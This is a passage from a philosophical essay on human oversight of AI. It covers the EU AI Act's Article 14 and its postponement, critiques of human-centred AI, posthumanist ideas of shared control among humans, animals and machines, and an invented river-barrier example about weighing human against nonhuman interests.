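Article 14 also has a modest justification. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount of oversight it requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Lawmakers could write this without a theory of human mastery, as long as they believed that supervised machines do less harm, a belief that could in principle be wrong.

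The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. It did not change the article's wording.

The postponement leaves a sizeable gap. The high-risk rules will apply to systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 that may never have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

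Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

Oversight may be especially hard to standardise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists several things that still lack clear standards, including when oversight is effective and when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to check that the person beside it would know when to press it. People can also approve a system's decisions without properly assessing them.

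### Plumwood's master model

Plumwood used the term “master model” for the pattern of thought behind Western ideas of human superiority. Biswas Mellamphy's *Re-thinking “Human-centric” AI* applies it to AI.

Philosophers ranked mind above body and humans above animals on the basis of reason. Plumwood writes that, under this ranking, freedom and virtue come to mean control over nature and distance from it.

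Philosophers then applied the same ranking to people. Aristotle argued that reason naturally rules the passions, and he defended slavery and male rule in the same way as human rule over animals. If women or slaves have less reason, ruling them appears natural and even good for them. Each ranking makes the others seem more plausible, which is why Plumwood thinks control over nature and control over people are linked.

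Reformers often raised the status of one group without challenging the ranking itself. Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's education and rights, but still measured human worth by reason and accepted "man's pre-eminence over the brute creation". According to Plumwood, people don't notice the model's assumptions because they take it for "simply a human model".

Biswas Mellamphy finds the same pattern in human-centred AI. Its supporters put humans in command and treat AI as a tool because humans have moral agency and AI does not. She concludes that this outlook may limit AI ethics, which "might even reproduce" the values behind past hierarchy and exclusion.

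The history is a good reason to distrust anyone who justifies control by the inferiority of what they control, but it does not show that supervising a machine wrongs anyone. Similar forms of control can differ morally because they affect those subject to them differently. Slavery is wrong because slaves have lives of their own, which their masters take over. A person who overrules a spam filter takes nothing from it, unless the filter has interests that nobody has noticed yet.

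The arguments for human command also don't fit the master model well. Bryson worries that a machine cannot pay or take the blame, and Boddington worries that humans are easy to manipulate. Neither worry depends on humans being the best reasoners. If an AI reasoned better than its supervisor, Aristotle's principle would put the AI in charge, so a ranking by reason would become an argument against human command.

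Biswas Mellamphy's conclusion is also about people, however, and that part does not depend on whether the machine has interests. Talk of human command can obscure which humans command which others. Estrada mentions Kiwibots, a company whose delivery robots in the San Francisco Bay Area relied on remote operators in Colombia. These operators were humans in the loop, but few people would describe them as masters. They earned less than two dollars an hour, which the owners said was above the local minimum wage.

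Nonhuman animals raise a different problem, because a farmer could supervise the AI in a poultry shed perfectly and still use it to pack in more hens. Plumwood's criticism applies to the farmer's treatment of the hens as mere resources, but it would apply equally if the farmer used no AI. Taking away the farmer's command over the software would not necessarily help the hens.

### Ryan's five assumptions

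The philosopher Mark Ryan criticises the literature on human-centred AI more directly. In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, he used ideas from Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* to examine 20 texts that promote the approach. Foucault argued that the unstated rules of a period determine what people can think and know in it. He also argued that the idea of "man" as both the one who studies and the thing studied appeared only around the end of the eighteenth century and might one day disappear.

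Ryan's abstract, which Foucault News (2025) reproduced, promises four assumptions and lists five:

- merging humans with AI is desirable and unproblematic;
- humans are not currently at the centre of AI;
- humans should be at the centre and guide its development;
- AI is the next step in a continuous path of human progress;
- more human control over AI will reduce harmful bias.

The texts describe merging with AI as a "symbiosis" or as power steering for the brain. Ryan objects that merging would make it unclear who the human at the centre is. People who cannot or will not merge, or the hybrids themselves, might come to count as less than fully human. This worry seems distant for most of the tools in question, since refusing to use a spellchecker, for example, does not make anyone count as less human. The pressure to use AI is easier to recognise. One author warns that those who do not use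 it will be slower than others and will fail to see events coming.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and leading advocate of human-centred AI, calls for a "Second Copernican Revolution" that would put humans at the centre in place of algorithms. Ryan points out that Copernicus did roughly the opposite, by moving humanity away from the centre. Ryan finds nobody who claims to be machine-centred, and concludes that advocates of human-centred AI are attacking a straw man. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Olivia Guest argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. For Guest, AI is a relationship in which artefacts appear to do human mental work, as an alarm clock does the work of people once paid to wake others.

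Advocates have a reasonable answer to both of them. An app that keeps teenagers scrolling until three in the morning is human-centred in the sense that its designers focused almost entirely on its users, but that does not make it good for teenagers. If "human-centred" means that designers should serve the people affected and not merely study them, then much existing technology is not human-centred. Shneiderman's complaint is then about whose interests designers serve, and it would be clearer to say so.

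Some advocates want humans at the centre for anti-colonial reasons. They say Western developers treat algorithms as perfectly rational and expect human knowledge to give way to them. Ryan replies that human-centred AI belongs to the same Western tradition, because its supporters regard AI as raw material for human purposes and do not let other cultures opt out. Both descriptions could be accurate, because someone who ranks everything by reason can place either humans or algorithms highest, depending on which they think reason better.

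Ryan follows Foucault in seeing history as a series of breaks, not as steady improvement or decline. AI might change what counts as knowledge, so it is risky to assume that a bit more human control will ensure progress. This is sensible, but many supporters of oversight could agree, since people who were sure that AI would bring progress would have less need for a way to stop it.

The argument about bias matters most for human command. Advocates say that bias enters AI through human data, human design and human interpretation, and recommend more human involvement to correct it. Strictly speaking, this position is logically consistent, although Ryan sees an inconsistency. Humans make most of the errors in company accounts, and human auditors find many of them because the auditors have a different job and different incentives. Human control reduces bias if the overseers can see what the designers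 missed and have no reason to ignore it.

This does not refute Ryan's deeper point, which is that harmful bias often comes from sorting people into categories at all, and that an overseer may have no power over that. Suppose a welfare office uses software to score claimants for the risk of fraud. Under Article 14, an overseer should be able to override any particular score, but someone else decided that the office would score people. More careful supervision could even make the practice look more respectable. Ryan suspects that large companies like human-centred AI because it sounds ethical and demands little, and calls this "human-washing".

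Twenty texts are a small sample of a literature in which a database search found 1,657 items. They show how advocates write, not how supervised systems behave. Ryan also acknowledges the criticism that Foucault offers no appealing alternative to humanism. The article is more convincing as a warning about slogans than as a case against keeping a human in charge.

### Human supremacy as a risk

Estrada objects that putting humans first in policy can endanger humans. He defines human supremacy as the view that public policy should systematically privilege human interests over others. The phrase comes from writers on animal rights and the environment, who chose it to echo "white supremacy." Estrada does not equate the experiences of robots with those of oppressed people, and he says he is not trying to liberate robots.

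Estrada's main example is Bryson's 2010 paper "Robots should be slaves", which argues that people have limited time and attention for relationships, so sympathy for robots may come at the expense of other people. It also argues that because humans design and own robots completely, they can avoid building any that would suffer from servitude. Bryson later apologised for the word "slave", but Estrada thinks her later reasoning is much the same. In a 2017 paper, she and her co-authors proposed that the law should prefer humans when equally weighty moral rights conflict, which they called "an uncontroversially light thumb on the scale".

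Estrada disputes that sympathy is scarce. Bryson and a co-author had earlier noted that the resources used to preserve the Mona Lisa could help people in need. Estrada answers that looking after art may make a society more caring. He seems right about sympathy, which can grow with practice, but less so about time. A lonely person who spends an hour with a robot can't spend that hour with a neighbour, although the neighbour may not have been available.

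Estrada and Bryson also disagree about what was wrong with slavery. Estrada complains that Bryson thinks the mistake was to enslave "the wrong things", whereas he objects to the ideology of domination itself. Bryson's position is more defensible than Estrada makes it sound. If a machine has no experiences and no projects, "enslaving" it is just a loaded word for using it. But Estrada has a further argument that would hold even if no machine ever had interests.

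He argues that a policy that protects humans and leaves everything else open to abuse needs a way to tell the two apart. Somebody must then classify people as well as machines, "if only so they are not mistaken for robots". Powerful institutions will usually do the classifying, and people they misclassify lose their protection, as happens in a very mild form when someone fails a CAPTCHA.

Social media provides more serious cases. People already use "bot" as an insult to discredit real users. When lawmakers proposed requiring bots to identify themselves, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worried that a blanket rule would also cover bots that people use for protected speech. In Mexico, human rights activists used bots to get around state censorship and draw attention to a report of abuses at Tanhuato, so silencing the bots would have silenced the activists too.

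These cases show that sorting humans from machines can be dangerous, but Estrada is too quick to call the result inevitable, because it depends on the policy. An inspector enforcing Article 14 has to confirm that the overseer is a person, which is not hard, but does not have to sort the public into humans and machines. A rule that only verified humans may speak online would be a much better example of what he fears.

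Estrada's favourite example also fits human command well. Darius Kazemi made a Twitter bot that spliced together the subjects of different headlines. Some of the results read like insults to transgender people, so he added a filter. He explained, "I just don't want my bots doing things that I wouldn't do myself." Estrada takes this as evidence that identifying with machines makes developers more responsible. That may well be true, but Kazemi took responsibility by correcting the bot, much as the Principles of Robotics would recommend.

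Estrada regards human rights as an important and useful tool that would work better if states applied it more consistently. He would try to reduce actual injustices without first deciding what an ideal bearer of rights is. A human overseer with a stop button would often help with that, so his argument allows human command in many cases, as long as nobody uses that command to justify a ranking.

### A wider idea of the human

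Critics of human-centred AI can keep the term. In *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI* (2024), Braun and Meacham criticise how people discuss human-centred AI and then try to improve that discussion. They borrow the "inhuman" from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who used the word partly to mean what remains unformed in people, as in early childhood, before society shapes them into competent adults.

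Braun and Meacham propose a broader view of the human that includes performativity, vulnerability and novelty. Performativity has several meanings in philosophy, and here it probably means that people become who they are through what they do. Braun and Meacham connect all three with social recognition and with epistemic injustice, which occurs when people are not believed because of prejudice, or when they lack the concepts to explain what has happened to them.

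This partly answers Plumwood's criticism, because people no longer have to be rational and in control to belong at the centre. The welfare claimant who cannot put her case in official language belongs there as much as the engineer. Vulnerability is also a better reason for human command than mastery, since people who can suffer from a decision have a claim to some say in it. Their capacity for novelty is a reason to let them overrule a prediction, because they may do something that their records do not suggest. Ryan would probably still worry about fixing any list of human traits, but a list that includes the capacity to become something new is at least harder to use to exclude people.

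A view this wide may not remain specifically about humans. Hens are vulnerable too, and some machines produce things their makers did not expect. Braun and Meacham could reply that a hen cannot suffer epistemic injustice or help oversee a machine. That would be a reason for leaving decisions to humans, but not for putting human interests first.

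## On the loop: sharing control in relational alliances

Critical posthumanists would replace human command with relational alliances, partnerships of humans and nonhumans in which nobody is master. They begin by describing what humans are, but the on-the-loop stance is about who should have control, and they usually give too little argument to get from one to the other.

### From what humans are to who should have control

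On this view, relations with animals, machines and environments make humans what they are. No party therefore controls these relations from outside, so humans should share control with nonhumans.

The claim about what humans are is fairly safe, and Hayles's idea of technogenesis supports it. She told Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, that taming fire changed the human jaw and tongue and so helped language to develop, and that nonhuman cells in the human body outnumber human ones by about ten to one. Biologists now think the ratio is closer to one to one, but even then nobody would be purely human.

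The next step depends on the premise that nobody can master what has shaped them, which is doubtful. Years of practice shape a violinist's hands and hearing, but the violinist still decides what to play. Posthumanists would do better to point to things that nobody decides, because people can control each use of a technology without controlling their relationship with it. Drivers control their cars from minute to minute, but cars have also helped to produce towns where many people can't shop or get to work without one, which no driver chose or can undo alone.

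This shows that human mastery is incomplete. To conclude that humans should share control, posthumanists need two more premises. The first is that nonhumans can use a share of control if they get it. The second is the moral premise that either nonhumans have a claim to a share or human mastery does so much harm that people should give some of it up. Without a moral premise, incomplete mastery could equally be a reason for humans to take more control. For example, people in a town that depends on cars might vote for buses.

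Hayles argues on moral grounds that the belief in human superiority is to blame for today's ecological crises, because it led people to exploit the planet without considering the harm. But this is mainly an argument for restraint, and people can restrain themselves without sharing control. Hayles (2025), in *Bacteria to AI*, also describes humans as the only species that can act on a global scale to prevent collapse, which gives them a role that none of their allies can fill.

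In *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti's Posthumanism*, the sociologists Carrigan and Porpora (2021) think that Braidotti and other posthumanists neglect this gap. They call translating claims about reality into social life "an uncertain process".

### Who counts as an ally

Braidotti's "transversal alliance" is an alliance of living beings. In the passage that Biswas Mellamphy quotes in *Re-thinking “Human-centric” AI*, life is a force that connects species and cuts across them (hence "transversal"), and it does not belong to humans alone. Krištofík traces the idea to the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who thought that everything belongs to a single substance. If so, no kind of being ranks above another by nature.

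Whether machines belong to this alliance depends on which of these ideas we stress. If the allies have life in common, a dog qualifies but a dishwasher does not. If they have Spinoza's substance in common, everything qualifies, and we can't infer from membership how to treat the members. Braidotti lists a high level of "technological mediation" and a new closeness to animals among the things that now structure human subjects. This suggests that machines matter to her partly because they connect the allies. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, give her a reading more favourable to machines and include "technological others" among the beings whose relations with us make us who we are.

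The philosopher Cynthia Willett bases her alliance on the social lives of animals. She opens *Interspecies Ethics* (2014) with elephants in Uganda. According to HVL's *Cynthia Willett*, a book report from a Norwegian university, poachers killed so many elephants that they destroyed the animals' communities, and the surviving groups began to fight one another. Willett thinks moral philosophers have overrated reason and language and overlooked communal ties like these.

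Willett thinks pity for the elephants is not enough, because it leaves the human above the animal as a helper. She wants a more equal relationship in which each side attends and responds to the other, as animals do in play. When two dogs play-fight, for example, each has to signal that its bites are not serious and hold back if the other yelps. Randall, in *Interspecies Ethics by Cynthia Willett*, recommends Willett's book but warns readers not to expect a complete moral programme. Willett's community also includes plants, although it is hard to see how they could take part in this kind of play.

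Machines do not clearly qualify on Willett's grounds. A robot dog can bring back a ball, but if it does not want to play and loses nothing when the game goes wrong, it only appears to reciprocate. The robot could qualify if we counted behaviour alone, but we would then miss the point about the elephants, which is that losing their communities hurt them.

Donna Haraway, a theorist of science and feminism, argued in "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) that the boundary between organism and machine had already broken down, using the cyborg, a hybrid of the two, to make her case. In *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), she turned to dogs, which have lived with people for so long that each species has shaped the other. Haraway calls the parties to such a shared history companion species, and she came to see cyborgs as junior members of the same family. Machines and animals therefore qualify on the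 same broad grounds, but a pacemaker cannot dislike what it is made to do, as a dog can when it refuses a jump in training.

Haraway calls this mutual shaping sympoiesis, or making together. Hayles finds the term useful but warns Damiani against completely dissolving the boundary around the organism. Her example is Anna Karenina, who kills all her microbes when she throws herself in front of a train. Since the microbes had everything to lose, Hayles says, Anna must have made that decision as an individual. Hayles wants a middle position, in which people sometimes act as individuals and sometimes as collectives of organisms.

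Hayles's own test for membership in an assemblage is cognition, which she defines broadly. In *Cognitive Assemblages* (2016), anything that uses information to make choices within a context is cognitive, whether or not it is conscious. A cognitive assemblage is a group of people, other organisms and machines connected by cognition. A nurse, a heart monitor and an automatic drug pump would form a small one. In *Unthought* (2017), she adds that an assemblage is not "merely an amorphous blob", so its members remain distinct.

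All living things pass Hayles's test, even bacteria. Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, gives the example of a tree that withdraws sap from its branches when temperatures fall in autumn, which makes the leaves drop. The tree has no concept of winter, but it responds to the cold as a sign of something that has not happened yet. *Bacteria to AI* extends the framework to some computational media, including AI.

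The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose theory of signs Hayles uses, denies that computers are cognitive. He thinks cognition developed in organisms that direct themselves towards survival and reproduction, whereas computers only carry out mechanical operations. Hayles replies that Deacon is wrong to expect cognitive beings to be autonomous. She argues that computers evolve through their partnership with people, with design and purpose replacing survival and reproduction.

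Animals and machines therefore pass the same test for different reasons, which matters for control. If a machine gets its purposes from its designers, giving the machine a share of control also gives a share to the designers or the company that pays them, whereas a cow that refuses to enter a stall is not acting for a company.

The philosopher Henry (2020), in *What Remains of the Human in the Anthropocene?*, goes further towards equality. She imagines a society of humans, animals, hybrids and artificial beings who are all free and equal "at least in principle", and places the burden of proof on anyone who would exclude some of them. But she gives them different duties, and making machines responsible for protecting humans is hard to reconcile with equality. Humans should treat sentient and intelligent creatures as ends and not as means, while machines should follow a basic law from Isaac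 Asimov's science fiction that forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm.

### Sharing control in practice

Any alliance that runs something, such as a hospital or a court, has to settle who sets its goals, who can object and who can stop it. Hayles (2022) writes in the chapter *Ethics for cognitive assemblages: Who's in charge here?* that cognitive assemblages now do most of the work in developed countries, but that few ethical frameworks suit them.

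A guide dog and its handler share control about as well as any human and nonhuman do. The handler chooses where to go, but trainers teach the dog to disobey a command that would lead the handler into danger, such as an order to step in front of a car. The dog can therefore stop them both by refusing. Still, the handler can end the partnership, and the dog had no say in entering it.

In *Are we Posthuman yet?*, the posthumanist international relations scholars Cudworth and Hobden make a similar point about dogs that find landmines. They regard these dogs as skilled partners who use their own knowledge in cooperation with a handler. They also say that humans conscript such animals, which have little choice.

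Automatic brakes, like the guide dog, can overrule a person who is about to make a mistake. But the dog is also in the road and has its own reasons to avoid the traffic. The brakes carry out a decision that engineers made earlier about when to overrule drivers, so some control passes through them from the driver to the manufacturer. This may make drivers safer, but calling it an alliance with the brakes is misleading.

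Nonhumans that cannot object need someone to speak for them. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave it two human guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by Māori tribes with interests in the river. The arrangement gives the river's needs a formal place in decisions, but people still have to work out what those needs are. An AI system could have guardians too, although its owner would probably want to choose them.

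Replika, a companion chatbot, is an example of an ally owned by a company. Pasandi and Pasandi report that users formed attachments to it, and that a Harvard Business School study found their mental health measurably worsened when the company changed the chatbot's personality. The company was a third party to the relationship and could change the chatbot without asking. Pasandi and Pasandi propose "relational impact assessments" to examine such effects. These would protect users without giving the chatbot any control. Pasandi and Pasandi also propose that AI systems receive moral consideration by degrees, though they do not claim that current systems are conscious.

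Biswas Mellamphy writes that critical posthumanism does not require humans to give up all oversight, which is one reason she still finds it weakly human-centred. She does not say how much oversight humans should keep. If they keep the power to stop everything, sharing control could amount to listening to more parties before deciding.

### Krištofík's plan for the AI Act

Krištofík, a legal scholar, tries to build a posthumanist alternative into the EU's AI Act. He objects that the "human-centric" approach defines humans by their opposition to machines, with AI as an outsider that has to prove it is trustworthy and humans as the ones who must control it. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, called the approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true". Krištofík takes this to mean that lawmakers never examined the approach, and that it does not suit technologies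 that blur the boundary between human thought and computation.

Krištofík also asks which humans are at the centre. An earlier working group on AI had listed the devaluation of human skills and the loss of self-determination among the risks, partly because people who lose their jobs may lose self-esteem. He concludes that the law protects the working, property-owning individual of liberal economics. This seems unfair to the working group, because people who own no property also mind losing their jobs, and probably mind more.

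The political theorist John Williams studied the demand for meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and found that it leaves out the people most affected, those who live under the drones. Something similar can happen with civilian AI. When a company uses software to choose whom to interview, the law gives powers to a human overseer, but the applicants may have no part in the loop.

Krištofík's alternative is an "ontocentric" law, centred on everything that exists. From Floridi he takes the idea that everything with an informational character has equal and inherent value and belongs to a shared environment, the infosphere. From Braidotti he takes the claim that relations form the human subject, along with her criticism of capitalism. He thinks their ideas fit together because both draw on Spinoza. He sets aside whether AI is conscious and whether it should be a legal person.

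He then rewrites human oversight as an "Ontocentric Article 14". People, machines and organisations would form an assemblage, and the law would keep the assemblage as a whole accountable. Developers would have to be transparent, monitoring would continue as long as the system ran, and understanding of the system would spread among the people involved with it. Oversight would no longer be a "single chokepoint" where somebody approves an output. Explanations would help everyone affected take part in governing the system, rather than mainly helping one overseer control it.

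Regulators would also give a voice to people the current approach excludes and assess environmental effects from the beginning. Krištofík notes that lawmakers added environmental protection to the Act's stated purpose only late in the drafting.

Much of this is sensible, but he gives all the tasks to humans, with developers disclosing and people monitoring and understanding. His plan spreads control among more people but gives machines none, so it does not share control between humans and nonhumans as the on-the-loop stance suggests. It also does not need the idea that everything has equal value, since a trade unionist who wanted workers to have a say over hiring software could support nearly all of it without that idea.

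The idea of equal value could even make it harder to protect people. Suppose a credit-scoring program wrongly rejects an applicant. If the two had equal value, it would be hard to justify deleting the program for the applicant's sake. Floridi allows that an informational object's value may be very small and that other values can override it. Krištofík avoids the difficulty by keeping human dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights as the law's goals, so these would decide the case rather than the infosphere.

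Krištofík also exaggerates the contrast with the present law. Article 14 mostly lets a system run while someone watches it, so approval at a single chokepoint describes it poorly. The Act already requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. He mainly adds a role for people outside the provider and the organisation using the system.

Krištofík's best evidence that assemblages can be accountable is a study of AI in courts by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella. As he reports it, accountability improves when courts make AI a full part of their workflow instead of treating it as a tool outside legal reasoning. This may well be true of courts, but they already have judges who sign their decisions, and they allow appeals. A company's hiring department may have no one who signs its decisions and no appeals process, and building AI further into its work would not add either.

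Krištofík does not say who could stop a system. If the hiring software started rejecting everyone over fifty, applicants might complain, an employee might notice the pattern and a developer might work out the cause. All of them would have done their part under the plan, but none would have clear authority to switch the software off, and each might reasonably wait for the others. Article 14's stop button might survive, since Krištofík wants to reinterpret the Act and redesign it gradually, but he also hopes for a more flexible framework that would not subject AI to "a rigid oversight". Spreading oversight makes someone more likely to notice a problem, but a specific person still needs the power to act on it.

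He is similarly optimistic about innovation and protection, which he thinks stop conflicting once we see that each depends on the other. They may depend on each other in the long run, but a company that wants to launch in May will still disagree with a regulator that wants tests until September.

### Machines designed as equals

In *Designing machines with autonomy*, Liu and Pschetz (2018) asked what a more equal relationship with machines might look like. The two University of Edinburgh designers began by giving or sending question cards to 40 interaction designers in Britain, and received 33 responses. The questions included how drones and guns would behave if they knew they were killing, when household appliances would destroy themselves, and when a robot would have the right to demand companionship.

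The respondents most often treated a machine's behaviour as the work of its human designer when answering the questions about harm. Most thought a machine would destroy itself when it was no longer useful or might harm its user, though one thought it might do so because it disliked its work. Liu and Pschetz concluded that designers struggle to think of machines as independent of humans, and attributed this to designers' training. The respondents may also simply have been right about existing machines.

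Liu and Pschetz then developed three concepts. In *Gatekeeper on the Mission*, household appliances form their own society and trade data they collect by observing people and one another. An internet router controls access, and a smart speaker ranks above a lamp because it can sense and compute more. The humans in the house cannot understand the router's signals and have no control over this society. This is a strange model of equality, because the machines have a hierarchy and the people they observe have no way to object.

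The *Perception Companion* comes closer to shared control. It asks people for their opinions on a subject such as Brexit, learns about their biases and asks further questions that invite them to reflect. Liu and Pschetz wanted to avoid the fate of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon promoting Nazis. People would keep the decisions, and the machine could object by asking questions, but it does not average their answers and announce a decision. Whoever chooses the subjects and defines what counts as a bias would still have considerable influence over the conversation.

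In *Poet on the Shore*, a robot wanders along a beach, senses the wind and the sea, and writes verses in the sand for the waves to wash away. It has no practical use, because Liu and Pschetz wanted a machine that neither serves people nor tries to be human. They hope people will identify with it and perhaps recognise its sensibility or even its rights. The robot and the people on the beach get along as equals partly because they have no decisions to make together.

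All three are provocations, and Liu and Pschetz report no trials of them. They also mention a more practical example, Bitbarista, a coffee machine from an earlier project that Pschetz worked on. It has its own Bitcoin wallet, sets its prices according to the market and its needs, and rewards people who clean it or refill its water tank. In a small way, it manages resources and gets humans to work for it. But its designers gave it those aims, and anyone nearby could presumably unplug it.

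### Who answers for what an alliance does

Carrigan and Porpora worry that alliances could help powerful people avoid responsibility. Braidotti sees extending legal status to nonhumans as progressive, and Carrigan and Porpora understand the appeal when the nonhuman is part of nature. But, much as Bryson feared, a company that replaced its workers with robots might use the robots' legal status to protect itself from lawsuits. Companies might also tighten their hold on personal data if the digital profiles they build of people gained some legal independence. Corporations have long been legal persons, and Braidotti would not welcome all the results.

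Carrigan and Porpora also object to Braidotti's treatment of blame. She thinks many human and nonhuman factors produce an event together, and she calls apportioning blame "not only ineffectual but also unjust". They reply that she asserts this without establishing it. She also says people cannot blame outside circumstances alone for their misfortunes. They point out that a politician could use the same idea to dismiss poverty as an excuse for crime, though they accept that this possible misuse does not refute her.

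Another objection is that alliances flatten the differences between kinds of agency, or capacities to act. It applies less to Braidotti, whom Carrigan and Porpora praise for keeping an account of the human subject, than to the actor-network theory associated with Latour, which describes people and things as actors in the same network. Cudworth and Hobden, who are posthumanists themselves, object that a flat ontology leaves no way to assess differences in power. Supporters of gun control accept that guns affect what people do, but they need not think that a gun is as responsible as the person who fires it.

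They solve this by distinguishing two kinds of agency. Things have "affective agency", meaning they have effects because of the social relations they are part of. Some animals have "transformative agency", because they can shape their own circumstances to some extent. A mine-clearing dog uses its senses, its training and its understanding of its handler, whereas a drone depends on the people who program it, launch it and authorise the war.

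This gives posthumanists a good reply to the worry about responsibility, because describing an alliance can reveal more people who are responsible. Cudworth and Hobden discuss Lauren Wilcox's study of a drone strike on Afghan civilians who had stopped to pray. Wilcox looked beyond the crew to the databases and algorithms that mark people as targets, the video that observers misread as a sign of something "nefarious", and the crew's fear for the troops on the ground. Each of these leads to somebody who could have acted differently, and an inquiry that blamed only the person who fired would miss most of them.

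The reply works only if the inquiry goes on to name people. Hayles's midway position allows this, since it leaves room for individual decisions within an assemblage. Braidotti's suspicion of blame makes naming people harder. The reply also makes alliances less equal than the word suggests. If Cudworth and Hobden are right, a dog has a better claim to a share of control than a drone, and only people can answer for what either does.

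## Whether human priority survives in relational alliances

If only people can answer for what an alliance does, they have a good reason to keep watching it and to keep some means of stopping it. Biswas Mellamphy thinks this is enough to leave critical posthumanists with some human priority. She makes the point in a few sentences of *Re-thinking “Human-centric” AI*, and her argument seems to have three premises:

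1. Critical posthumanism does not require humans to give up oversight.
2. Humans who keep oversight have a special status among nonhumans.
3. Giving humans a special status is anthropocentric, "however weak" the anthropocentrism may be.

She concludes that critical posthumanism remains anthropocentric.

This argument has a small gap at the start, because a theory can allow humans to keep oversight without requiring them to. A critical posthumanist could therefore avoid the conclusion by giving all oversight to nonhumans.

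Few posthumanists seem to want to give up human priority over technology. Krištofík promises that his version of the AI Act will stay oriented towards the human. *Critical Posthumanism Ten Years On* (2024) accepts that technology and culture evolve together but argues against technological autonomy, the idea that technology follows a course of its own. Anyone who thinks people help to direct technology has little reason to want them to stop. *Humanism strikes back?* treats technical development without human supervision as different in kind from other ways in which matter acts. A posthumanist who agrees could let a river change its course and still want people to be able to switch off a machine.

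### A role or a rank

The premise that oversight gives humans a special status is more doubtful, because a unique status need not be a higher one. When one of a group of friends stays sober to drive the others home, she alone holds the keys, but nobody thinks her life matters more than theirs.

*Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (Sætra, 2021) distinguishes moral patients, who have a claim to moral consideration, from moral agents, who also have a duty to consider the claims of others. Moral agents need at least some ability to perceive and understand those claims. A hen can be a patient without being an agent, so humans may have duties that hens lack without outranking hens.

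Arne Næss, the Norwegian philosopher behind deep ecology, held a similar view. According to Sætra, Næss thought humans were the first species able to understand how their behaviour affects other beings and to change it for that reason. He also rejected the idea that humans have superior moral value, and gave even midges and ticks the same right to flourish. Even if he was wrong to extend that right so far, it is consistent to give humans a special role and deny them a higher rank.

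"Special status" in Biswas Mellamphy's argument could therefore mean either a role or a rank. Oversight clearly gives humans a special role, but Næss accepted such a role and was hardly anthropocentric in the sense Biswas Mellamphy is attacking. A special rank would be anthropocentric, but oversight does not establish that humans have one.

Biswas Mellamphy could reply that the driver loses her role if she starts drinking, but humans do not hold theirs on a similar condition. If humans oversee an AI system only because they are better at it, they should hand over the job once something else can do all of it better, including answering for mistakes. People who would refuse to hand it over under any circumstances want to keep it because they are human. Biswas Mellamphy says that critical posthumanists retain assumptions about why humans "should expect to maintain a special status", and that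 expectation sounds more like an entitlement than a temporary job.

Humans also decide which abilities matter in an alliance and test whether any other partner has them, whereas the driver's friends can all see whether she is sober. Humans may test other partners fairly and admit them on merit, but they still control the test.

Her criticism therefore holds for one part of human priority. Humans who keep oversight have priority in making decisions, whatever they believe about their own worth, but this does not mean that their interests come first.

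### A river barrier

An invented example separates the two parts. Residents, fish and a computer form an alliance to run a barrier across a tidal river. Closing the barrier keeps the residents' cellars dry but stops the fish from migrating. On some common scale, closing it is worth +10 to the residents and −30 to the fish. The computer calculates a score for closing:

H + wN

H is the effect on humans, N is the effect on the fish, and w is the weight given to the fish. The gate closes if the score is above zero and otherwise stays open.

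| Weight given to fish (w) | Score for closing | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Closes |
| 0.2 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Closes |
| 0.5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Stays open |
| 1 | 10 − 30 = −20 | Stays open |

The decision flips at w = 1/3, where the harm to the fish cancels the benefit to the residents. At w = 0.5 the gate stands open every spring, even though each unit of harm to the fish still counts for half as much as a unit of benefit to a resident. The open gate therefore doesn't show that the residents treat fish as equals.

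At w = 1 the formula no longer favours human interests, but people chose w and measured N, and they can reset both. Sætra would say that ethical anthropocentrism has gone, because humans no longer matter more than everything else, but axiological anthropocentrism remains, because humans still assign other beings their value.

The residents could change the outcome without openly resetting the weight. Only the product of w and N affects the score, so halving the estimate of harm has the same effect as halving the weight. At w = 0.5, the gate closes if the estimated harm drops below 20. A town council that wanted dry cellars could keep a weight that looks generous and hire an ecologist who is likely to estimate less harm.

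Human priority can return to this alliance in four ways. Humans may keep a veto over the gate, speak for the fish, choose which creatures get a weight by how closely they resemble humans, or use human concepts for the whole calculation. Some of these are much easier to remove than others.

### The veto

The residents have a veto if they can work the gate by hand regardless of the score. Removing the veto is technically simple, since they could take out the manual switch or pass a law against closing the gate during the migration. People bind themselves like this fairly often, as when a bank manager installs a time lock and cannot open the vault at night even if she wants to.

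A relational alliance can remove people's everyday veto, but it cannot easily remove their power to change the rules. If the residents installed a time lock, they would lose their veto over the gate on a particular night, but they could usually remove the lock later or redesign the system. Giving up the veto would also be risky, because nobody could close the gate if a sensor failed during a storm, or open it for the fish if it jammed shut.

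However, keeping a veto does not always give a person much priority. In an essay on the paradoxes of anthropocentrism in AI, published in *Vectoral Agents* (Markelj and Celis Bueno, 2025), Sara Baranzoni asks which humans OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have in mind when they promise to benefit humanity. She thinks such promises assume an unchanging humanity that relates to everything else by domination, as a master uses a servant for his own ends. People who think this way can imagine the machine as the master, but not a different kind of relationship.

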